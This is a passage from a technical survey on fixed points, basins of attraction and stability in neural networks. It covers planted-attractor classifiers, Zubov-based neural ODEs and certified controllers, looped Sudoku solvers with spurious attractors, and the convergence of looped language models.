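| Fashion-MNIST | 89.2% | 89.5% | 80 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.4% | 84.7% | 1.2 times |

They state that their classifier has no advantage in accuracy, training effort or computation. On Fashion-MNIST, stopping after 43 of the 80 time steps nearly halves the computation with hardly any loss of accuracy, but the classifier still needs about 43 times as much computation as the ordinary network.

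The disadvantage on CIFAR-10 is small because both classifiers receive their input from a convolutional network that turns each photograph into 320 numbers. This network holds 91% of the weights, and the planted points don't explain how it works. An analyst can follow the state from those 320 numbers to a class, but the convolutional network may already have done much of the work of recognising the object.

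In return, the design allows what Pacifico and colleagues call dynamical interpretability, studying a network through its velocity field instead of its individual weights. Planting fixed points adds reference points whose positions and meanings are known from the start.

This works well in two dimensions. Pacifico and colleagues trained a classifier on two interleaved spirals, and it reached 92.2% accuracy. They could draw the whole field and see which fixed point each part of the plane leads to. They could also read off a provisional label at any moment. Half of the test points had their final label within the first tenth of the running time. When each spiral made two turns instead of one, the share of points that switched at least twice between the right and the wrong label rose from 8% to 40%.

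Pacifico and colleagues report eigenvalues and accuracy over time for the image classifiers, but they don't map the basins, and nobody can draw a 784-dimensional field. If the network labels a shirt as a coat, the image started on the coat's side of a boundary, but this only restates the mistake. Explaining it would require knowing where the boundary lies and which features move an image across it.

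### An attractor that nobody planted

The planted points also may not be the only attractors. Pacifico and colleagues show this with two classes in a plane, a disk and a ring around it. They planted both fixed points outside the ring, at (1.5, 0) for the disk and (−1.5, 0) for the ring. Trajectories of a differential equation can't cross, so the disk can't pass through the ring to reach its fixed point.

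Training instead produced an attractor inside the disk, at about (0.43, 0.02), and the disk's points settled there. None of the disk's test points ended within 0.3 of their planted point. Accuracy was still 93.4%, because the unplanned attractor happened to be nearer to the correct planted point than to the wrong one. An analyst who examined only the planted points would have missed the attractor where half of the data settled.

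Giving the state a third coordinate, initially zero, solved the problem by letting the disk pass below the ring. Then 94% of the disk's test points ended within 0.3 of their planted point, and overall accuracy rose to 99.5%. The number of dimensions therefore affects whether the planted points describe what the network does.

Some older attractor networks have an energy function that decreases over time, which guarantees that the state will settle. Pacifico and colleagues point out that their classifier has no such guarantee, because its weight matrices needn't be symmetric. An analyst therefore has to establish the basins for each trained network.

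### Lyapunov functions and the edge of a basin

In *Learning Locally Stable Neural ODEs and Their Regions of Attraction*, Harting, Johansson and colleagues (2026) start with an energy function V and construct the velocity field f around it. V is a Lyapunov function, which means it is zero at the fixed point, is positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory. Because V changes at the rate ∇V · f, an analyst can check whether it falls without solving the differential equation.

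Suppose V falls throughout a bounded set of states where V < c. No trajectory can leave this set, because V would have to rise to c on the way out. Every trajectory that starts in the set therefore converges to the fixed point, so the set is a certified part of the region of attraction.

The certified region may be much smaller than the full region of attraction. In dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(2 + x), every trajectory that starts between −2 and 1 converges to 0, and V = x² decreases everywhere in that interval except at 0. But the sets where x² < c are symmetric around 0, so the largest one that fits inside the interval runs from −1 to 1 and misses a third of the region of attraction.

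A condition that goes back to the mathematician V. I. Zubov gives the whole region. In the version that Harting and colleagues use, it reads

∇V · f = −(1 − V²)φ,

where φ is zero at the fixed point and positive elsewhere, and V approaches 1 at the edge of the region. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where V < 1.

The equation dx/dt = −x + x³ is the first section's example with all its arrows reversed, so 0 is now stable and −1 and 1 are unstable. With V = x²,

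∇V · f = 2x(−x + x³) = −2x²(1 − x²).

Since 1 − V² = 1 − x⁴ = (1 − x²)(1 + x²), the condition holds with φ = 2x²/(1 + x²). V reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, so the region of attraction is (−1, 1).

The factor 1 − V² makes the region's edge exact. It is positive inside the region, so V falls, and zero at the edge, so V stays at 1. Outside the region it is negative, so V rises and the state can't enter. A trajectory that starts at 0.9 converges to 0, and one that starts at 1.1 moves away.

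Different choices of φ give different functions V with the same edge. With φ = x², the solution is V = x²/(2 − x²), which also reaches 1 at −1 and 1. Harting and colleagues prove that a suitable V exists for any sufficiently smooth system whose linearisation at the fixed point is stable. Their V is the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) of a total, which they get by adding up the squared distance from the fixed point along the whole trajectory. The total is finite for a state that converges but grows without limit toward the edge, so V approaches 1 there.

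### Making a network satisfy the condition

Calculating this V directly would require the true system's trajectory from every state. Harting and colleagues instead train three networks together. One outputs a provisional velocity f₀, one outputs V, and one outputs ω, which is positive everywhere except at the fixed point. A final step, the projection layer, combines them. With v as the direction in which V rises fastest, the layer computes

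f = f₀ − v(v · f₀) − vω(1 − V²).

The second term removes the component of f₀ that would change V, and the third replaces it with one of the size Zubov's condition requires. The dot product of the sum with ∇V is −|∇V|ω(1 − V²), which satisfies the condition with φ = |∇V|ω. The condition therefore holds for any weights, just as A₁S = Y did in the classifier.

In two dimensions, let V = x² + y², and suppose that at each of the following states f₀ is (0.3, 0.5) and ω is 0.5:

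| State | V | Corrected velocity | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0) | 0.36 | (−0.44, 0.5) | inward |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (0, 0.5) | along the edge |
| (1.2, 0) | 1.44 | (0.54, 0.5) | outward |

Earlier projection layers made every state converge. A 2019 layer by Kolter and Manek, for example, requires V to fall everywhere at a rate of at least αV, for some positive α. For the equation dx/dt = −x + x³, with V = x² and α = 1, the velocity at x = 1.2 can then be at most −0.6, but the true velocity is 0.53. Choosing a different V or α doesn't help, because the layer sends every state to the fixed point, while the true system moves states with |x| > 1 away from it. Some later layers allow several stable points, but they don't give an explicit region of attraction for each.

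Harting and colleagues also prove that their design can approximate any system of the kind they consider, inside its region of attraction. The proof assumes that the networks for V and ω can approximate every function they might need to. It is an open question whether the networks they used can do this.

The loss measures how well the network reproduces recorded trajectories, but only those that start in the region where V < 1. Two further terms adjust the boundary of this region during training. One lowers V at the starting point of any recorded trajectory that starts outside the current region and later enters it. The other raises V at the starting point of any that starts inside and later leaves.

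### How well the learned region matches the true one

Harting and colleagues tested the design on three systems with two variables each. Two were versions of the Van der Pol oscillator run backward in time, and the third was a model of two machines in a power grid. They compared the design with an established method that searches for a polynomial V and proves that V falls by writing certain expressions as sums of squares. "Accuracy" in the table is the share of test states correctly classified as converging or not. "Precision" is the share of states in the estimated region that converge.

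| System | Accuracy, Harting and colleagues | Accuracy, sum of squares | Precision, Harting and colleagues | Precision, sum of squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol, milder version | 98.8% | 93.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Van der Pol, stiffer version | 97.9% | 84.8% | 99.3% | 100% |
| Power grid | 96.5% | 64.8% | 96.7% | 100% |

The learned regions were more accurate in all three cases, even though the sum-of-squares method had the systems' equations and the neural ODE had only trajectories. The power-grid comparison is less fair, because the sum-of-squares method works with polynomials and had to approximate that system's sine functions. The sum-of-squares method's only mistakes were to leave out states that do converge. In the power-grid model, 3.3% of the states in the neural ODE's region don't converge in the true system, which is a more dangerous kind of mistake for an engineer who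 needs to know which states are safe.

The results for whole trajectories were mixed. On the milder Van der Pol system, the new design had an average relative error of 0.018, compared with 0.603 for Kolter and Manek's globally stable layer. On the stiffer version, the averages were similar, at 0.524 and 0.571, but the new design's median error was far lower (0.078 against 0.653), so a few of its trajectories must have had very large errors. On the power-grid model, the globally stable layer was better, with an average of 0.075 against 0.162. Harting and colleagues note that a small change to this system's field would make it globally stable, so the older layer's stability requirement restricts it little there.

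The design handles only one fixed point, and the engineer must know its position in advance. It has not yet been extended to several fixed points, which a memory or a classifier would require.

### Certifying a network after training

Engineers can also train a network first and then try to prove that it is stable. One approach replaces each nonlinear unit with quadratic bounds on its behaviour and searches for a V that decreases for every behaviour the bounds allow. This reduces the search to matrix inequalities that a computer can solve. According to Harting and colleagues, the inequalities take a lot of computation to solve for networks with many neurons, and the resulting regions of attraction are generally too small.

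Another approach trains a network to represent V, then uses an automated solver to either find a state where V fails to fall or prove that none exists. Near the fixed point, the rate of change of V approaches zero, so a solver with finite tolerance may fail to determine whether it is negative. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) reports a method that also verifies the area near the fixed point, which earlier methods left unverified. The certified region can also be smaller than the true region of attraction. In *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026), the solver dReal certified a controller that holds an iron ball at a set height, but V also fell at many states outside the certified region, which suggests that the true region is larger.

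In *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026) trained one small network to balance a pendulum upright and another to represent V, using the same type of network for V as Harting and colleagues. To certify the controller, they divided a square of the state space into boxes and used an optimiser to calculate, for each box, an upper limit on how much V could change in one time step. If every limit is negative, V falls throughout the square.

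A trajectory could leave the square while V falls, so only a set of the form V < c that fits inside the square counts as certified. This set covered an average of 132 units of area in a square of 576. Checking further rings around the square, without retraining, enlarged it to 821. The whole process, including training, took about four minutes. With a simple quadratic V, the certified area was 60 before the enlargement and 324 after it. But on Ledesma Martin and Pauli's other task, steering a vehicle along a circular path, the quadratic V certified more than twice as much area as the neural one after the enlargement. The size of a certified region therefore depends on V as well as on the controller. They exclude a small area around the fixed point, so they don't prove that the pendulum comes to rest exactly upright.

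Verification time rises steeply with the number of variables. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) extended a program for verifying neural networks and used it to certify controllers for two-variable systems in about four seconds each, 30 to 10,000 times faster than dReal. A system with four variables, a pole balanced on a cart, took 21 hours. For a flying vehicle with six variables, it took 58 hours to prove only that states can't leave a certain region, not that they converge. For a system with 12 variables, the researchers had no proof and relied on about a million simulated trajectories, all of which converged.

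Harting and colleagues' design doesn't need this final check, because it satisfies Zubov's condition by construction. They tested it only on systems with at most two variables, so it isn't known how well training would find the right region in systems as large as these.

### What the guarantee covers

Harting and colleagues' design gives the exact region of attraction for the trained network, but the physical system behind the data may have a different one. Suppose a network has learned dx/dt = −x + x³, while the true system is dx/dt = −x + 1.05x³. The network's region of attraction around 0 extends to |x| = 1, but the true region ends at about |x| = 0.976, so a trajectory starting at 0.98 converges to 0 in the network and escapes in the true system.

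The projection layer's formula shows how much error the guarantee can tolerate. If the learned velocity at some state is wrong by at most e, V is still certain to fall there in the true system as long as

e < ω(1 − V²).

The right-hand side shrinks to zero at the edge of the region, so even a tiny velocity error e can change what happens to states near the edge. An engineer with a reliable bound on e could use a smaller region, V < c, and prove that the physical system stays inside it. But a finite set of trajectories can't provide that bound without further assumptions about how the system behaves between them.

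The same caution applies to controllers certified after training. Ledesma Martin and Pauli's proof concerns the pendulum's textbook equations, advanced in steps of 0.05 seconds. In one benchmark from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), verification programs must certify a controller for a quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors. The benchmark represents the aircraft by a shallow ReLU network trained to approximate its motion. A successful proof shows that the controller stabilises this network, but not that the aircraft behaves enough like the network for the result to apply to it.

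## Small recursive models that solve Sudoku

Pacifico and colleagues' classifier has ten answers, so they could plant a fixed point for each one. A 9×9 Sudoku has more than 10²¹ possible completed grids, so a network that solves puzzles by settling at a fixed point has to form the right one from the clues. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) introduced HRM, a small network whose training method assumes that the network settles at a fixed point. Other researchers then tested this assumption, found that it often fails, and changed the training to make it hold more often.

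### How HRM works

HRM has 27 million weights. It learned from 1,000 puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard puzzles, and from altered copies of them. Its state z holds 512 numbers for each of the 81 cells. One round of computation, a segment, passes the state and the puzzle x through the same transformer layers and returns a new state:

z(i+1) = F(z(i), x).

After at most 16 segments, an output layer turns the state into a completed grid. A small halting unit can end the run earlier.

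Within each segment, a fast module updates a low-level state at every step, and a slow module updates a high-level state less often. Researchers disagree about whether this hierarchy matters. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several analyses in which simpler models do about as well, and one in which merging the two states lowers accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026), a recurrent transformer without the hierarchy solved 51.4% of 500 test puzzles at one point in training, but only 25.4% two epochs later. Fixed-point analysis does not need to settle this question, because HRM resets the low-level state at the start of every segment. Only the high-level state carries over, so F can stand for all the computation within a segment.

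### The one-step gradient

Training a recurrent network usually means working backward through all its steps, which takes a lot of memory. HRM's training measures the error after every segment and treats the state that entered the segment as a constant, so it never works backward through earlier segments.

The justification starts from a fixed point, z* = F(z*, x), where F also depends on the weights θ. A small change in θ changes F directly and also moves z*, so

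dz*/dθ = J dz*/dθ + ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian at z*. Solving for dz*/dθ gives

dz*/dθ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ = (I + J + J² + …) ∂F/∂θ.

The series converges if all eigenvalues of J have size below one. The one-step gradient keeps only the first term, ∂F/∂θ.

With F(z) = λz + θ, for example, the fixed point is θ/(1 − λ) and its sensitivity to θ is 1/(1 − λ). That sensitivity is about 1.11 for λ = 0.1 and 10 for λ = 0.9, while the one-step gradient is 1 in both cases. The error affects only the size of the training step in one dimension, but in many dimensions it can also affect the direction, because each mode has its own eigenvalue.

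The derivation therefore requires a state at rest and a small J, but the resting state doesn't have to encode the correct grid. *Less is More* (2025) avoids both requirements in a smaller model, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), by backpropagating through a full round of updates. Replacing the one-step approximation in this way raised TRM's accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 56.5% to 87.4%.

### Failing with one empty cell

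Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, tested whether HRM stays at the solution once it reaches it. On the hard test puzzles, further segments left a correct output unchanged. They then blanked out one row or a single cell in completed grids, and HRM kept its answer stable on only about 75% of these puzzles. Sometimes it found the solution in the first two segments and then overwrote it. In rarer cases it failed throughout, even with one cell missing. HRM's design doesn't force it to copy the given digits into its answer, so it can get those wrong as well.

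Ren and Liu blame the training data for the failures on easy puzzles. Every training puzzle was extremely hard, and the training pushed every segment to produce the whole solution at once. HRM received nearly solved grids only late in training, when its own earlier segments began to produce them. Ren and Liu added an easier copy of each training puzzle, with a random share of the empty cells filled in. The failures on easy puzzles disappeared, and accuracy on the hard ones rose from 55.0% to 59.9%. This shows that the architecture can learn to stay at a solution, but most failures on hard puzzles must have had another cause.

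### Plateaus and spurious fixed points

Averaged over many puzzles, HRM's error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single hard puzzle, it drops quickly to a moderate level and stays there for many segments before falling suddenly to zero, if it ever does. The average smooths out these sudden drops because they happen at different segments for different puzzles. For example, if HRM solved 5% of the remaining puzzles in each segment, the unsolved share would fall smoothly to 44% after 16 segments, even if the error on each solved puzzle had dropped suddenly.

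Ren and Liu plotted the path of the state for individual puzzles and distinguished four modes:

| Mode | What the state does | Final grid |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial success | reaches the solution within a few segments and stays | correct |
| Non-trivial success | lingers near one point, then leaps to the solution | correct |
| Trivial failure | wanders or oscillates | wrong |
| Non-trivial failure | settles at a spurious fixed point | wrong |

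For one puzzle with a non-trivial success, HRM was started from many points on a plane through the correct fixed point and the misleading one. States closer to the correct point reached it in one or two segments, while those closer to the misleading point stayed there for many segments, and some never left.

Ren and Liu call both points attractors, but HRM adds no noise, and without noise a state can't leave a stable fixed point. If the state does leave, it must have been passing a saddle or a slow point, which would also explain the plateau. Suppose the displacement from a saddle grows by a factor of 1.5 per segment. A displacement of 0.01 reaches 1 after about 11 segments, but a displacement of 0.001 needs about 17, which is one more than HRM allows. The first run would look like a sudden success and the second like a permanent failure, even though the displacement grows at the same rate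 in both. The eigenvalues of the Jacobian at the misleading point would show whether it is a saddle or an attractor.

At least some very small models have spurious attractors, meaning true attracting fixed points that correspond to wrong answers. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) studies networks trained on 4×4 Sudoku and gives 51 computer-assisted proofs that changing the model's input can make such a fixed point disappear in a bifurcation. The state may still end at another wrong answer afterwards.

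To find out what makes a wrong grid attractive, Ren and Liu scored grids by their rule violations, adding up the surplus copies of each digit in every row, column and box. A legal grid scores 0, and changing one of its cells raises the score to 3, because the new digit appears twice in its row, column and box. In their example, the misleading point was a shallow local minimum of this score. On the way from there to the correct point, the score rose slightly and then fell to 0. They caution against concluding yet that HRM minimises the score. The score doesn't account for the clues, so a legal grid that contradicts them would also score 0.

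### More attempts at the same puzzle

If HRM gets stuck near a wrong answer, a disturbance might free it. Disturbing the state directly didn't work reliably, so Ren and Liu varied the puzzle and the weights instead. They swapped digits, for example turning every 3 into a 7 and vice versa, which gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM processes as a new one. They also ran ten checkpoints from the second half of training. In both cases, they took a majority vote among the runs that the halting unit had ended.

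| Runs | Original training puzzles | With easier copies added |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 55.0% | 59.9% |
| Ten saved networks | 64.2% | 79.3% |
| Swapped digits (nine extra versions) | 73.2% | 78.4% |
| Both | 85.4% | 96.9% |

The easier training puzzles added 4.9 points to a single run, but 11.5 points when Ren and Liu also used both other methods. Those two methods require more computation, about a hundred runs per answer if every saved network processes every version of a puzzle.

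Ren and Liu conclude that HRM is "guessing". It settles at the first fixed point it reaches, most segments bring it no closer to the solution, and it benefits from extra attempts in a way that careful reasoning would not.

Park and Rusch (2026) complicate this account in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*. They used a numerical solver to search trained models for fixed points that encode the correct grid. In HRM they found one for 55.2% of puzzles, almost exactly the share that HRM solves. If the other puzzles have no correct fixed point, no new starting state could lead HRM to the solution. Swapping digits or switching to another saved network still could, because both change F and therefore the vector field. But the solver may have missed correct fixed points that HRM doesn't reach, so the match doesn't prove that the other puzzles have none.

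The results on mazes are harder to interpret because most of these mazes have several shortest paths and the dataset accepts only one. The combined methods raised HRM's accuracy at finding shortest paths from 74.5% to 93.3%. Spurious attractors were rare, and most failures came from the state moving on after it should have stopped. Some of this movement may be between equally good answers.

### Equilibrium Reasoners

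Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026) interpret looped models quite differently in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, the source of the problem with the mazes. They hypothesise that these models can solve new puzzles because they learn attractors that depend on the puzzle and encode valid solutions. On this view, a spurious fixed point is a flaw in what the model has learned, and better training can reduce it.

The first experiment tested how much repetition matters. A feedforward network with 42 separate blocks solved 93.8% of its training puzzles but only 2.6% of new ones. Two blocks repeated 21 times, which takes the same number of layer evaluations, solved 32.6% of new puzzles. Much longer runs, with a weight update after every segment, raised this to 74.7%, and adding a hierarchy and a learned halting unit raised it to 84.8%. Having fewer weights can't explain the gain, since a feedforward network with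 only four layers solved 1.8%. These results show that repetition helps, but they don't show whether it helps by creating attractors.

Huang and colleagues then made two changes to the training. HRM and TRM always start from the same state, whereas an Equilibrium Reasoner starts from a random one, so training shapes a larger part of the state space. They also added a little noise ε to every update:

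z(k+1) = z(k) + 0.95[f(z(k), x) − z(k)] + 0.01ε(k).

The noise should help the state leave weak wrong attractors. The trained model can run for longer on a puzzle than it did in training, and from many random starts. Each maze in this table has only one shortest path.

| Model and computation | Sudoku-Extreme | Mazes |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, 16 iterations | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Trained with random starts | 86.0% | 68.6% |
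| Trained with random starts and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same, 64 iterations | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same, 64 iterations from each of 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

Most of the improvement on mazes comes from the new training, but on Sudoku the training adds only 1.6 points, and the other 13.4 come from 512 times as much computation. The increase from 93.0% to 99.8% also means that some runs succeed and others fail on at least 6.8% of the puzzles. On those puzzles, an Equilibrium Reasoner behaves much as Ren and Liu describe.

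Running the model many times helps only if there is a way to pick a correct run. If the correct basin of attraction covers 5% of the starting states, 128 random starts will include at least one from it 99.9% of the time, but a majority vote may still choose a wrong answer. Huang and colleagues pick the run with the smallest residual, |f(z, x) − z|, which is how far the next update would move the state. In the baseline model, this method could do worse than a majority vote, because states at spurious attractors also have small residuals. After training with random starts and noise, it did at least as well as the vote.

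They also work out when a small residual guarantees a correct answer. If f is a contraction within a basin, with constant L < 1, then

|z − z*| ≤ |f(z, x) − z| / (1 − L).

With L = 0.9 and a residual of 0.01, the state is within 0.1 of the fixed point z*. The answer is correct if z* encodes the correct grid and each correct digit scores higher than the other digits by a large enough margin. The residual doesn't establish either condition.

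### Convergence as a stopping rule

A looped model needs a stopping rule, and *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) notes that the model's answer can depend on which rule is used. HRM uses a separate halting unit. A model that settles at fixed points could instead stop when its state stops changing.

The Attractor Models in *Solve the Loop* (Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad, 2026) go further by defining the answer as the fixed point itself. A solver looks for this point by combining several recent states, which is usually faster than repeating the update, and stops once the residual is small relative to the state. The paper reports 91.4% on Sudoku-Extreme for a model with 27 million weights and 54.3% for one with 7 million. Other researchers who tried to reproduce the larger model reached only 71.4%.

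In a version of the same design for language, a separate network proposes a starting state. After training, this proposal lies so close to the fixed point that removing the solver makes little difference. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad call this equilibrium internalisation. It limits what an analyst can learn from the fixed point, because the proposing network has already done most of the computation.

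The 71.4% comes from Movahedi, Milovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed-Point Reasoners*. Their own model, FPRM, has 7 million weights and no hierarchy, stops when its residual is small, and solved 94.2% of Sudoku-Extreme. On some puzzles its state kept oscillating around a fixed point and never met the stopping rule. They therefore mix each new state with the old one,

g(z) = ηf(z, x) + (1 − η)z,

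and lower η when the residual stops improving. This damping leaves the fixed points where they are but turns an eigenvalue λ into 1 − η(1 − λ). If λ = −1.05, the state jumps from side to side and moves slowly outward. With η = 0.5 the eigenvalue becomes −0.025, and the oscillation dies out almost immediately. If λ = 1.05, it becomes 1.025, and the state still leaves. Enough damping can stabilise any fixed point whose eigenvalues all have real part below one, including a fixed point that encodes a wrong grid.

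Convergence doesn't prove that an answer is correct. Park and Rusch found that FPRM stopped on every test puzzle, but 8.9% of its answers were wrong. In their own model, QRR, parts of the state can rotate without affecting the answer, and the stopping rule ignores this rotation. QRR stopped on 98.0% of the puzzles, and only 0.1% of those answers were wrong.

*Flow Reasoning Models* (Helbling, Bryutkin and colleagues, 2026) traces spurious fixed points to a mismatch between training and use. The paper's model feeds its predicted grid back into itself, so people can read its state as a candidate solution. In conventional training, the prediction it receives comes from a single pass over a noisy copy of the correct grid. When the model solves a new puzzle, it repeatedly feeds back its own predictions, including any confident mistakes. Conventional training never covers such states, so the model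 doesn't learn to correct them.

Their remedy, Fixed-Point Forcing, trains the model on predictions from its own repeated runs and leaves the architecture and loss unchanged. Average accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme over three training runs rose from 32.6% to 99.2%. Before the change, wrong answers had larger residuals than correct ones only half the time, so the residual gave no information about correctness. Afterwards, wrong answers almost always had the larger residual. Helbling and colleagues still describe convergence as a sign of success, not a formal certificate.

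This is the best evidence that training on the right states can remove spurious fixed points. It also supports Ren and Liu's diagnosis, since their easier puzzles similarly gave HRM practice with nearly solved grids.

### Guessing or settling?

In both accounts, looped models can have correct and spurious fixed points. The accounts differ on whether the updates before the solution appears bring the model any closer to it. A flat error curve can't show which account is right, because a state leaving a saddle makes steady progress long before the output changes.

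A better test would follow the whole state during the plateau. If its distance from the misleading point grows by a constant factor per segment, an analyst could predict from the first few segments when the solution will appear. If there is no such pattern and the timing can't be predicted, "guessing" is the better description. An example from Huang and colleagues doesn't fit either account neatly. In one puzzle, TRM switched a cell repeatedly between 2 and 6, and once to 3, before the grid became consistent.

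The plots in Ren and Liu's paper and in Huang and colleagues' paper can't replace this test, because they show the state only along two principal components, the two directions in which the recorded states vary most. HRM's state has about 41,000 numbers. Movement at right angles to the plot is invisible, so a state that seems to rest may still be moving, and two states that seem close may be far apart. The earlier example with the separatrix x = y² has the same problem with only two variables. The starts (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) lead to different memories, but a plot of x alone shows them as the same point.

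Ren and Liu found a clean line between two basins, but their evidence comes from one puzzle and from starting states exactly on the plotted plane. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (2026) maps random two-dimensional slices of the state space in several models, including FPRM and an Equilibrium Reasoner with its noise switched off. On hard puzzles the basins had fractal boundaries, so a tiny change in the starting state could change the answer. The Equilibrium Reasoner ran for only 24 iterations, and some of the fine detail may come from runs that hadn't settled. If the pattern holds for longer runs, the model's answer to a hard puzzle could be unpredictable in practice, even though the model follows a fixed rule.

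Park and Rusch avoid the problem with plots by working in the full state space. Near correct fixed points, they found a slowly fading oscillation in which the state spirals in HRM and flips from side to side in FPRM. They used the Jacobian to predict the effect of halving or removing this oscillation once and then letting the model run normally. The predictions closely matched how the state then moved and how long it took to settle, with nothing fitted to those runs.

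This is a strong test of the linear description, but it covers only states already close to the solution, and Park and Rusch limited it to cases where one oscillation fades more slowly than everything else. The same kind of motion seems to be useful earlier in a run, since accuracy fell when they kept suppressing FPRM's flips before its answer had settled. What the flips contribute to finding the solution is still unknown.

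## Language models with and without repeated layers

Looped language models process text much as the recursive models process Sudoku puzzles. A transformer holds a list of numbers for each token (a word or part of a word), and a looped model passes these lists through the same layers several times before it predicts the next token. Every pass applies the same update, so for a given text the model has a single vector field and its state may reach a fixed point. Ordinary language models use each layer only once per prediction, so a fixed point is much harder to define for them.

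### Three models that settle and one that drifts

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) ran four looped models on 256 school-level maths problems for up to 128 passes. After every pass, they measured how far each layer's state was from its value at the 128th pass.

| Model | Layers in the loop | Typical passes in training | Receives the input again at each pass | Result |
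|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn-0125 | 4 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Retrofitted Llama | 6 | 32 | yes | settles |
| Parcae 770M | 6 | 8 | yes | settles |
| Ouro 1.4B | 24 | 4 | no | drifts |

The distance is zero at the 128th pass by definition, so the useful result is how early it becomes small. It became small quickly in three models, while Ouro's state kept moving. The measurement can't distinguish a fixed point from a slow point and, like any forward simulation, it can't find saddles.

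The states of a few tokens in Huginn keep circling or sliding steadily in one direction and never settle. Blayney and colleagues found this in about 0.02% of tokens, and in 0.14% when a long description of an assistant's personality preceded the problem. They caution that these figures depend on thresholds they chose by eye. Their procedure counts a token as settled if its state points in nearly the same direction as the final state on 90% of passes, so it would also include tokens in a small orbit.

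### Why each layer has its own fixed point

Suppose the loop has two layers, B₁ and B₂, and that a full pass leaves the state x* unchanged, so B₂(B₁(x*)) = x*. Let y* = B₁(x*) be the state between the two layers. Applying B₂ and then B₁ to y* gives

B₁(B₂(y*)) = B₁(x*) = y*,

so y* is a fixed point of the loop that starts between the layers. The same argument works for any number of layers. Each position in the loop has its own resting state, and the model goes round the same closed path on every pass. Blayney and colleagues call this a cyclic fixed point.

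For example, let B₁ halve a number and B₂ add 1. The loop that starts before B₁ computes x/2 + 1, whose fixed point is 2. The loop that starts after B₁ computes (y + 1)/2, whose fixed point is 1. The state therefore alternates between 2 and 1, although neither number is a fixed point of either layer. Both versions of the loop have slope ½. In higher dimensions, the Jacobians of a loop also have the same eigenvalues whichever layer it starts from, so the resting states are either all stable or all unstable.

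Attention patterns specify how much each token draws on each earlier one. They settle once the states do, because each layer computes its pattern from the current states using the same weights on every pass. Blayney and colleagues prove that the change in a pattern from one pass to the next is at most a constant times the change in the layer's state. Over eight passes, each layer's pattern was most similar to its own pattern on other passes. The same was true of Ouro, so similar patterns over a few passes don't show that a model will settle.

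They also measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. In most of the models, the spread went through the same sequence on every pass that it goes through once in a comparable ordinary transformer. Huginn matched no known ordinary model, but a simple classifier applied to its states became much better at answering multiple-choice questions over the first ten or so passes, then levelled off. The passes evidently add useful information, but these measurements don't explain how a particular resting state encodes an answer.

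### Feeding the input back

The three models that settle all receive the original input again at every pass, which researchers call input injection. Without it, the state a model settles at may not depend on the text. For example, the update x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) sends every starting state to 0. Adding the input e at every pass gives x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + e, which settles at 2e and so still depends on the text.

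Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, write the update of a looped model as

x(t+1) = Ax(t) + Be + R(x(t), e),

where A and B are matrices and R contains everything nonlinear. If R is left out, the state settles when all eigenvalues of A have size below one. Without input injection, A is the identity matrix and all its eigenvalues are exactly one, so the linear part does nothing to stop the state drifting.

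Models with injection often combine the old state and the input through a learned matrix, and A is the part of that matrix that multiplies the state. Blayney and colleagues show that a standard way of choosing the initial weights keeps the sizes of A's eigenvalues below one in a wide network. Under the common Xavier scheme, the largest eigenvalue has size about 0.82. After training, this size was 0.48 in the retrofitted Llama, 0.45 and 0.52 in two similar conversions of ordinary models, and 0.24 in Huginn.

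Linearising at a fixed point gives a Jacobian equal to A plus the slope of R. These numbers leave out R, so we can't conclude from them that the models are stable. In one dimension, A = 0.5 with a slope of 0.7 gives 1.2, which is unstable, while A = 1 with a slope of −0.3 gives 0.7, which is stable. Blayney and colleagues add that the equation doesn't apply to Huginn or Ouro at all, because both rescale the state in a way that prevents separating out R. We can therefore infer little about Huginn's stability from its value of 0.24.

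Their experiments with untrained 12-layer models are better evidence. Most designs settled with input injection, and none did without it. Ouro's arrangement of rescaling steps remained unstable even with injection. For one design, they also computed the eigenvalues of the whole loop's Jacobian and found that injection moved them inside the stable range.

One unstable design seemed to converge when its state was compared only by direction with a later state, which served as the approximate fixed point. The state was in fact growing without limit, but its direction barely changed because each pass added so little relative to the state's length.

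### More passes than in training

A model whose state has settled should give the same answer after further passes, but a drifting model may not. *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tests Ouro, again the drifting model, on five sets of maths problems. The table gives Ouro's average accuracy with and without further training.

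| Model | 2 passes | 4 passes | 8 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro | 64.5% | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| Ouro with ordinary further training | 65.3% | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| Ouro with STARS | 66.9% | 74.2% | 65.6% |

Yang and colleagues' remedy, STARS, varies the number of passes during training and penalises a rough estimate of the Jacobian's largest eigenvalue at the states the model visits. On four-digit addition, a small model trained this way stayed at 100% accuracy however many passes it made. STARS reduced the decline on the maths problems but didn't eliminate it.

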